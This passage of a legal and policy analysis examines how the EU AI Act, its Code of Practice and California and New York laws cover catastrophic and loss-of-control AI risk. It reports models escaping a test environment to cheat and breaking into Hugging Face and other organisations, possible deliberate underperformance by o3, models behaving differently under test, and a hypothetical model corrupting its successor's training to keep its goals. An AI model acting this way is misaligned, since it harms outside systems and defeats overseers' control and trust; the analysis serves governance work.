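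The experts chose to move discrimination to the Code's second list, although they called the risks on that list serious. Public concern about discrimination could have stayed the same while the legal duty to assess it disappeared.

### Extinction and the right to life

Human extinction would violate everyone's right to life, so advocates could in principle have presented extreme risk as a fundamental rights issue. Article 2 of the EU Charter protects that right, and the Charter gives it the same meaning as the equivalent article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that governments must protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them.

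This duty extends to dangerous industries. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived nearby, two years after experts had warned of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found that the authorities had violated the right to life. It held that states must have rules for licensing, running and supervising dangerous activities. The case for regulating AI developers would run as follows:

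1. A state must regulate an activity if it knows, or ought to know, that the activity seriously endangers people's lives.
2. Training and running very capable AI models is such an activity.
3. The state must therefore regulate it before anyone dies.

The second step is difficult because experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, and the court does not expect governments to guard against every imaginable danger. In Istanbul, by contrast, the authorities had an expert report about a particular site and a known gas.

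A climate case shows how far judges may be willing to extend human rights protection. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had done too little to protect people from climate change, a danger that threatens nearly everyone and will grow over decades. But it relied on the right to private and family life, and did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. It accepted a complaint from an association but refused to hear four of its members as individuals, because climate change did not affect them severely enough compared with other people. The judges could also rely on a scientific consensus about climate change, while no such consensus exists about loss of control over AI.

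The fundamental rights argument is easier to make for misuse. In 2018 the UN's Human Rights Committee wrote that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. It also said that states must take the measures needed to keep such weapons out of private hands. A government that let companies sell a model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen might well breach that duty.

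Even a successful argument based on the right to life would cover only part of what people mean by existential risk. Many who fear extinction think the worst part is that billions of future people would never exist, but courts protect the right to life only of people who are or have been alive. The right therefore covers catastrophic risk, including the deaths of everyone now living, but not the loss of humanity's future.

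Presenting loss of control as a threat to the right to life would also have had little legal benefit under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of systemic risk already mentions public health and safety. The political benefit might have been larger. In 2025, people on both sides used "fundamental rights" to mean discrimination, privacy and free expression, which made loss of control look like a competing concern. An advocate who invoked the right to life could have argued that rights and safety belonged on the same list.

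Advocates did not make this argument prominently in Brussels, if they made it at all. *Civil society's urgent warning*, which two of their organisations signed, does not mention the right to life. In the third draft and the final Code, the examples of risks to fundamental rights include privacy and free expression but not life.

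## The Hugging Face incident and models not yet on the market

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models did this to cheat on the test, and it was the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

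The damage was small compared with what the advocates feared. But many accounts of how people could lose control of AI begin with a model getting out of the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code of Practice.

OpenAI first named two models, including its flagship, Sol. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's later technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Nobody outside OpenAI could buy that model, which made the incident a hard test for a law built on product safety.

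### The exceptions for research

Four provisions of the AI Act matter here:

1. Article 2(1) applies the rules on general-purpose models to companies that place such models on the EU market. OpenAI is one of these companies, but it has not placed every model it builds on the market.
2. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and so out of the rules on systemic risk.
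3. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service.
4. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

These exceptions make sense for most products, and few people would want a university to file safety paperwork before trying out an idea. But the exceptions also seem to cover an internal test of an unreleased model, however capable it is.

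Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also quotes him as saying that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He is only partly right about that. Recital 110 mentions control problems and models that copy themselves, so legislators had thought about escape, but they seem not to have considered that it could happen before release. The draft articles that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in 2022 had the same weakness, because they made the assessment a condition of selling a system.

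The New York Times was less certain than Scannell. According to its September report, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it was unclear whether the Commission had the power to act on the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release.

### Whether an escape brings a model under the Act

The Commission thinks it can apply the Act despite the exceptions. An official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

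The Act gives this view limited support, because none of its exceptions ends when a model causes harm. The exception in Article 2(8) does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such a test as a trial to gather data. The escaped models were in the real world, but nobody at OpenAI meant to try them out on Hugging Face.

The escaped agent may also have been "put into service". Under the Act, this means supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either for a customer's first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. Scannell called applying those words to an escape "a bit of a stretch".

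The Act also applies when people in the EU use the output of an AI system from elsewhere. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines this rule as one of the arguments for covering models that companies use only internally. The rule is also a poor fit for an escape. The break-in had effects in the EU, but nobody there was using the model's output, and Recital 22 refers to output *intended* for use in the EU.

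The Commission's best argument is probably that the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. On Scannell's reading, a company could let the same unreleased model break into one European business after another, and the Act would never apply unless the company sold the model. A court might hesitate to accept that result, even though other laws would still apply. In the United States, for example, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

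A second theory is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory does not depend on treating an escape as a sale. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attributes it to people familiar with the matter. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their most capable models, as well as from their sale and use. OpenAI already sells such models in the EU, so it has this duty.

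But the duty concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) excludes unreleased research models. The theory would be stronger if the research model was an early version of something OpenAI later sold. It would also be stronger if Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, because tests of Sol would then have taken place after its release.

The Commission's approach to AI takes effect later than EU law on genetically modified micro-organisms, which include viruses. Under a 2009 directive, a laboratory must assess the risks and notify the authorities before it first starts work with such organisms, whether or not it will ever sell anything. The directive did not need a market reason because it rests on the treaty's environmental powers, not on Article 114. On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, enforcement begins after a model has escaped. That is still useful after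 a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because the regulator can make the company improve its security, but it might be too late if the escaped model could cause a catastrophe.

### A model used only to build its successor

AI companies also use models internally for ordinary work, sometimes long before release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. A company may also keep a model to itself permanently.

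People who fear loss of control are especially worried about the internal use of models to design, train or improve the next ones. If AI does a growing share of this research, models may gain capabilities faster than people can understand or check them.

Suppose a company in California trains a very capable model that it keeps on its own servers and never intends to sell. The model writes most of the code for its successor and manages the training. A year later, the company sells the successor in the EU.

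On Scannell's reading, the Act does not cover the first model. It covers the successor once that model goes on sale, and a company that has signed the Code must assess the successor before then. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so the assessment has to consider whether the successor can do this. But the assessment covers only the successor, and the model that built it may already have been automating AI research for a year.

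If a model gave its successor a hidden goal, on purpose or by accident, the Commission's approach would make little difference. Because the first model had not escaped, officials would have no reason to step in until the successor was on the market.

Andrš argues that models which companies never release may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 supports this argument. It says the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. This implies that the duties can apply when the internal process is essential. In the example, the company could not have offered the successor without the model that built it.

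The company can reasonably reply that "essential for providing a product" could mean essential to running it, as when an internal model checks every customer's request. If the phrase also covered development, almost any research tool could count. Article 3(63), which is binding, also expressly excludes models used for development.

However, that exclusion applies to research "before" a model is placed on the market, which seems to assume that research always leads to a sale. The first model in the example will never be sold. The company could argue that the model's whole lifecycle therefore falls before placement on the market, while the AI Office could argue that the exclusion was not written for such a model.

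The exemption for scientific research is no easier to apply. It requires research to be the model's sole purpose, so it would not cover a model the company also used to draft contracts or answer the sales team's questions. Lawyers could also dispute whether developing a commercial product is scientific research. Pistillo considers this exemption particularly complex and calls the coverage of internal use an open question.

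| Reading of the Act | An unreleased model breaks into a European company | An unreleased model builds its successor and never escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development is exempt until release | Not covered | Not covered; the successor is covered once on sale |
| An escape that affects the EU market triggers the Act | Covered after the escape | Not covered |
| Internal use can count if it is essential to a product | Depends on what the company used the model for | Probably covered |
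| Providers must assess risks from development | Covered if linked to a model on the market | Possibly covered, through the assessment of the successor |

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is less ambiguous because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

### Which incidents companies must report

OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the break-in. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to Euronext. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident, but may not require one for future incidents.

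Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Whether an incident is serious depends on its consequences. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

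- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The break-in at Hugging Face could qualify as serious harm to property. If it exposed people's personal data, it might also qualify as a breach of obligations that protect their rights. But DLA Piper warns that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all.

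A definition based on harm makes reporting depend partly on luck. If a model breaks out of its test and an engineer notices before it reaches anyone else, none of the listed harms has occurred. Yet the model may have behaved exactly as it would have in a disaster, and other companies could learn from the case. The directive on micro-organisms defines accidents more broadly, to include an unintended release that *could* endanger people or the environment.

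The Code of Practice covers some of these cases, since signatories must report a serious security breach in which a model copies itself to an outside computer, even if the copy has harmed nobody. But a failed escape attempt is probably not such a breach.

A model that builds its successor is the hardest case for a reporting rule. If engineers found that it had been changing the successor's training data to preserve its own goals, this would be among the most alarming discoveries an AI company could make. But nobody outside the company would have been harmed, no model would have left the company, and the company might argue that it has no duties for the first model. The AI Office would then have to rely on the company's goodwill or a whistleblower to learn of it.

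The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, met Henna Virkkunen in early October. Euronews reported that the experts said leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that they were concerned many incidents might go unreported. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk or to a specific, identifiable risk from a model.

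### The AI Office's powers and staff

Until August 2026, the Commission could examine a model only with the company's consent. OpenAI gave it access to a new model in June. Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to its Claude Mythos model, but declined to meet members of Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency to discuss the model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once its powers began.

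The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the break-in. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information.

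OpenAI might also have a defence based on timing. Providers had been bound by the duties since August 2025, but the break-in happened before the Commission could fine anyone, and OpenAI could dispute whether the new powers apply to events in July.

On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously spoken of a recall in connection with particular incidents. But a recall is a remedy for products that people have already bought, so there is nothing to recall if a company uses a model only on its own servers. The Commission could threaten action against the company's other models instead, but it would have to connect the breach to them.

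In March 2026, the Commission published draft procedural rules that would partly determine how deeply officials can look into a model. The rules would let evaluators access the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on, at every level available to the company's own staff. Under them, the Commission could also make a company switch off any logging that would reveal how officials were testing the model.

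FLI supported these rules, and its style of argument had changed little since 2022. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) called the power to impose urgent interim measures "indispensable to credible product safety legislation". It justified access to weights by noting that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could not rule out that OpenAI's o3 was underperforming on purpose. FLI also asked for access to versions without safeguards, and for longer evaluations because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

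These requests address the deception that people worried about extinction expect from a dangerous model, and FLI could phrase them all in the language of product testing. But such procedural rules cannot change which models the Act covers.

In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and in September the New York Times reported about 40 in the AI safety unit. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100. Axel Voss, by then a prominent critic of the Commission's response, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

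### What the Commission asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Two days later, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The safety unit therefore had little more than one employee per company it was questioning.

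Virkkunen confirmed the requests the same week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, without naming the companies. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers, which the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had asked for in 2025.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that one subject of the first requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech five days later she mentioned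 two others, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

The Commission sent the two companies further questions in November. Uuk (2026) summarises them in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, based on a report by Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

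These questions are good evidence that the advocates' approach worked. An EU regulator was asking the leading AI companies whether they could contain their models and see what the models were doing, and could fine any that refused to answer. Loss of control was already on the list of systemic risks that the Commission gave when enforcement began (Fortune, 2026), so the regulator did not have to claim that AI might kill everyone. Officials would have had much weaker grounds for asking under the Commission's 2021 draft, or under the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted in November 2023.

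In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

There are two reasons for caution about the European result. First, the companies had told the Commission about the incidents before it had any power to fine them, so they might have answered many of these questions anyway. Second, although the AI Office can clearly ask how a company protects a model that is on sale in the EU, lawyers dispute whether it can investigate a test of an unreleased model. Because of this dispute, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as a test of the Act's reach.

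By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, found a breach or imposed a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

### Ways to close the gap

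The Commission could publish guidelines stating that a model counts as placed on the market if a company's internal use of it is essential to a product sold in the EU. This would be quick and would build on Recital 97, but it would be open to challenge because guidelines do not bind the courts.

Legislators could instead amend the Act to limit the research exceptions to models below the threshold of 10^25 operations, which would leave nearly all universities and small companies exempt. They could require any provider that sells in the EU to assess its larger models, including unreleased ones. The duty would still depend on access to the market, which might help justify it under Article 114. The obstacle is political, since Parliament and the Council had just spent part of 2026 postponing some of the Act's existing rules.

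The liability rules that Kim van Sparrentak and other MEPs want could also make companies more careful with internal models. But when a model corrupts its successor, the company may have no outside victim to compensate.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain focused on enforcing the existing rules. In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Stuart Russell and two MEPs joined, they wrote of a "seismic shift in systemic risk" and of loss-of-control incidents that had hit European IT systems. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' statements, for example about how much computing power they use.

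Verification would help with internal models even if the law stayed the same. Officials cannot ask about a model they don't know exists, but verification could reveal a very large training run, which a company would find hard to explain if it had released nothing that required it. The letter also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed. The board could matter for models that a company trains and uses entirely outside Europe, where EU market law is weakest.

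Virkkunen expects more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If the Commission opens a case and fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Judges might then decide how far the Act applies to models not yet on the market before legislators return to the question.

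## Speaking openly of catastrophe, in Europe and in US law

In late February 2026, five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Stuart Russell presented members of the European Parliament with the argument that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had left out of its position papers. He told them that companies were trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He said most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10% and 50% if the companies succeeded, and he compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet.

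The account comes from PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. PauseAI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked the MEPs to support a pause. He called the AI Act an important law but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to build superintelligence.

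Russell's range is higher than the median estimates in the best-known survey. In late 2023, nearly 2,800 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Even 5% would be an extraordinary risk to accept. But an MEP who doubted Russell's figures could not check them, while anyone could check FLI's claim that a bank can't repair a model it did not train.

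Fournes pointed to Europe's role in chipmaking rather than to EU market law. The machines needed to make advanced AI chips come from ASML, a Dutch company, and contain German optics. In one respect this gives Europe more leverage than the AI Act does, because it could affect a company that trains a model in California and never sells it in Europe. The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, would largely decide whether to use that leverage. He also argued that other countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and could do the same for AI.

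The MEPs were sympathetic. Ondřej Kolář said that "something terrible might happen" if nobody regulated the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont saw momentum towards a moratorium, and Brando Benifei agreed that loss of control was a real threat. PauseAI had good reason to quote the most sympathetic replies, but none of those it quotes mentions extinction. Although this meeting dealt more openly with existential risk than the others, PauseAI quotes another speaker, FLI's head of European policy Risto Uuk, on jobs. He predicted that within four years employers would no longer need managerial skills.

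### The Commission adopts the warnings

By September the Commission's leaders were also speaking more bluntly. In 2023, Ursula von der Leyen had already repeated a warning about extinction. In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, she talked about hacking "on a level we never thought possible", AI agents that had escaped their environments, and models that improve themselves. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she said the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on such models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she added.

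Her proposed response was mild by comparison. According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), she would invite the leading American AI companies to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The phrase comes from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

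Uuk welcomed the Commission president's directness but wanted to know what Europe would do "if a system cannot be shown to remain under meaningful human control". Her speech described the danger in stark terms but did not answer that question. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times found later that month that she and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow.

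Six days after the speech, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission published a joint statement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wanted mandatory tests before a model's launch and assessments by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities passed agreed thresholds. Under the AI Act, by contrast, passing a threshold mainly creates duties for the company that built the model.

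The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign the statement, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India. Henna Virkkunen said soon afterwards that the EU would keep seeking an agreement, although President Trump had called existential risk from AI a "hoax".

In November France launched its own initiative, the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. By then companies and governments were willing to talk about losing control of AI, but CeSIA, the French safety group, objected that the call did not bind them to do anything about it.

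### Inspectors and a restraint treaty

In the Strasbourg debate of 22 October, several MEPs compared the possible dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Soares reports two proposals that followed from the comparison.

Axel Voss wanted inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. His plan also included incident reports and compulsory tests. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those on arms control, with binding rules for the United States and China. He wanted to build it on the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7, which does not include China, had agreed a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023.

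Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, and an inspector can measure how much enriched uranium a country has. The nearest equivalent for AI is the chips used in training, which are hard to hide because they fill large buildings and use a lot of power. Counting them would help reveal a very large training run but would not show what the finished model could do. A copy of the model can also run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

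Voss's proposal was inspired by nuclear weapons, but it relied on an idea from product safety law, that AI systems should be tested before they enter the market. Unless inspectors could also visit companies that were not about to sell anything, his plan would share the AI Act's main weakness, because a developer could avoid the tests by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.

Support for rules abroad did not mean support for rules at home. Arba Kokalari, for instance, opposed further regulation in the EU. Alexandra Geese, another German Green, worried that governments would leave the matter to the companies. She said technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay.

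### What Parliament voted for in November

On 12 November 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution calling for an international AI agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

Most of the resolution concerns the use of AI in elections, public administration and the EU's own institutions. According to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026), MEPs asked for human oversight, a preference for European AI tools, a reform of electoral law, and new Charter rights covering people's identity and likeness. They also proposed an "AI observatory" within Parliament, at no extra cost. The treaty passage concerns "technologies with global security and societal implications" and calls for the EU to take a leading role.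 The EUbusiness summary mentions neither extinction nor a moratorium.

The resolution is not binding, and an MEP could have voted for it out of concern about deepfakes or dependence on American software, so the 405 votes don't show that 405 members wanted a non-proliferation treaty for AI. Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had planned to discuss "a possible International Convention on Artificial Intelligence" on 14 April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026), so the idea of an AI treaty was not simply a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face.

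Also in 2026, MEPs approved the EU's signature of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Excluding abstentions, 82% voted for the convention and 75% for the November resolution, but the two texts differ in too many ways for that gap to mean much. More importantly, the rights convention already existed, while the non-proliferation agreement had only been requested.

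Under the nuclear treaty of 1968, most countries agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five kept theirs and promised to work towards disarmament. If an AI treaty followed that model, the United States and China would probably be in the position of those five, and other countries would have to give something up. Most MEPs would not welcome that result, since they used the same resolution to demand "strategic autonomy" for Europe in AI.

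### The safety groups' letter

The open letter that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent to EU leaders that month was much closer to the older style. Russell, who had made his comparison with Russian roulette nine months earlier, supported it, as did the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. According to Uuk, the organisations argued that systemic risk had changed because the latest models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous hacking abilities. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties relied on companies' own declarations, and added that their proposals would benefit European businesses, as FLI had said of its own proposals in 2022.

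Embarrassment is unlikely to explain the choice of terms this time, because von der Leyen had talked about self-improving AI in the State of the Union address and one of the letter's supporters had told MEPs that humanity might die out.

A simpler reason is that the letter was mainly about enforcement. In 2021 "systemic risk" was one of several terms advocates could have used. By 2026 it was the condition for the AI Office's strongest powers, so anyone who wanted the office to evaluate a model or take it off the market had to show that the model posed a systemic risk. If the letter had argued about extinction instead, officials would have had to work out which of their powers applied.

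Others who began with extinction reached much the same conclusion. Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund, argued in a blog post titled *Could AI kill us all?* that the more important question was whether people would remain in control. According to Uuk's summary, Lehtonen wanted the AI Act implemented effectively and updated as the technology changed.

### From a British ban to an American definition

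British campaigners have asked for more than these groups. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, then urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI published their letter, which calls superintelligence a "national and international security threat". Unlike the EU, a national parliament can legislate on that basis.

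The government declined to support the bill. The signatories had also asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and later that month he said he wanted to broker one. Speaking openly had attracted prominent supporters and may have helped prompt his statement, but it had not produced a ban.

In the United States, state legislators have written catastrophe into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model, or its storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

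- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

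There are exceptions for lawful activity by the federal government, for harm the model did not materially contribute to, and for information people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The final version uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and applies from January 2027.

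### Two scenarios under both definitions

Suppose a terrorist pays for access to a model sold in California and the EU, uses it to design a pathogen, and kills 200 people. Suppose also that another company's model, which is not for sale, gets out of an internal test and shuts down a hospital group's computers. Twelve patients die, and the damage comes to €300 million. Both models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

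| | Pathogen made by a customer | Escape of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Probably covered | Disputed, because the model is not on the market |
| SB 53 | Covered, unless the help was publicly available elsewhere | Covered if the company could foresee a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The pathogen is the easier case, because a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess the risk of biological weapons anyway. A company that has not signed might argue that an older model could have given the terrorist the same help, so the risk is not "specific to" the most advanced models. SB 53 leaves less room for this argument, since information from another AI model does not count as publicly available.

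The escape shows more clearly what each definition leaves out. California's definition covers models still in development and expressly mentions a model that evades its developer's control. But twelve deaths are well below the threshold, so the company could argue that an attack on one hospital group was never likely to kill more than 50 people. The state could reply that the definition concerns what might have happened, and that an escaped model able to disable one hospital group can also disable ten.

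If 60 patients had died, California's case would be much easier. The answer under the AI Act would hardly change, since the number of deaths does not affect whether a company has placed a model on the market.

A numerical threshold also gives companies and officials a definite figure to refer to when they disagree. Article 3(65) gives no figure, so they could argue about whether twelve deaths amount to a significant impact on the EU market. But SB 53 has no higher category for larger disasters. It puts the risk of 51 deaths in the same category as the risk of everyone dying, and its operative definition does not mention extinction.

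California's definition fits some kinds of existential risk worse than the EU's does. Humanity could permanently lose its prospects without a massacre, for example if AI models gradually took over companies and governments until people could no longer change their own future. There might be no single incident, no injuries and no destroyed property. The EU's definition at least mentions harm to "society as a whole". A legislator who wants to cover this danger may have to accept a somewhat vague definition.

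### What companies must do, and what happens if they don't

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risk from models they use internally. The table compares these duties with those under the AI Act and its Code of Practice.

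| | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company, which must justify its choice to the AI Office | The company |
| Outside testing before release | Required by the Code, with two exceptions | Not required, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part |
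| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Can the regulator restrict or withdraw a model? | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The maximum EU fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. California would have to prove several hundred separate violations to reach that amount. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main advantage over California is that companies must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours.

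California's SB 53 does better on openness than the EU's Code. It requires developers to publish their plans and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under the Code, the detailed reports go to the AI Office, and companies publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk. SB 53 also protects employees who warn that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk.

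Its reporting rules would not cover every escape. A company must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, so it would have to report the hospital case even though that falls below the threshold of 50. It would probably have to report an incident like July's, with no reported injuries, only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, had done so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and had thereby shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

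In 2024 California's legislators had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or other critical harm. The bill was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument in Brussels ten months earlier. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, dropped the prohibition and relied on transparency.

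New York's law changed in a similar way. The 2025 version also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut both fines by 90%.

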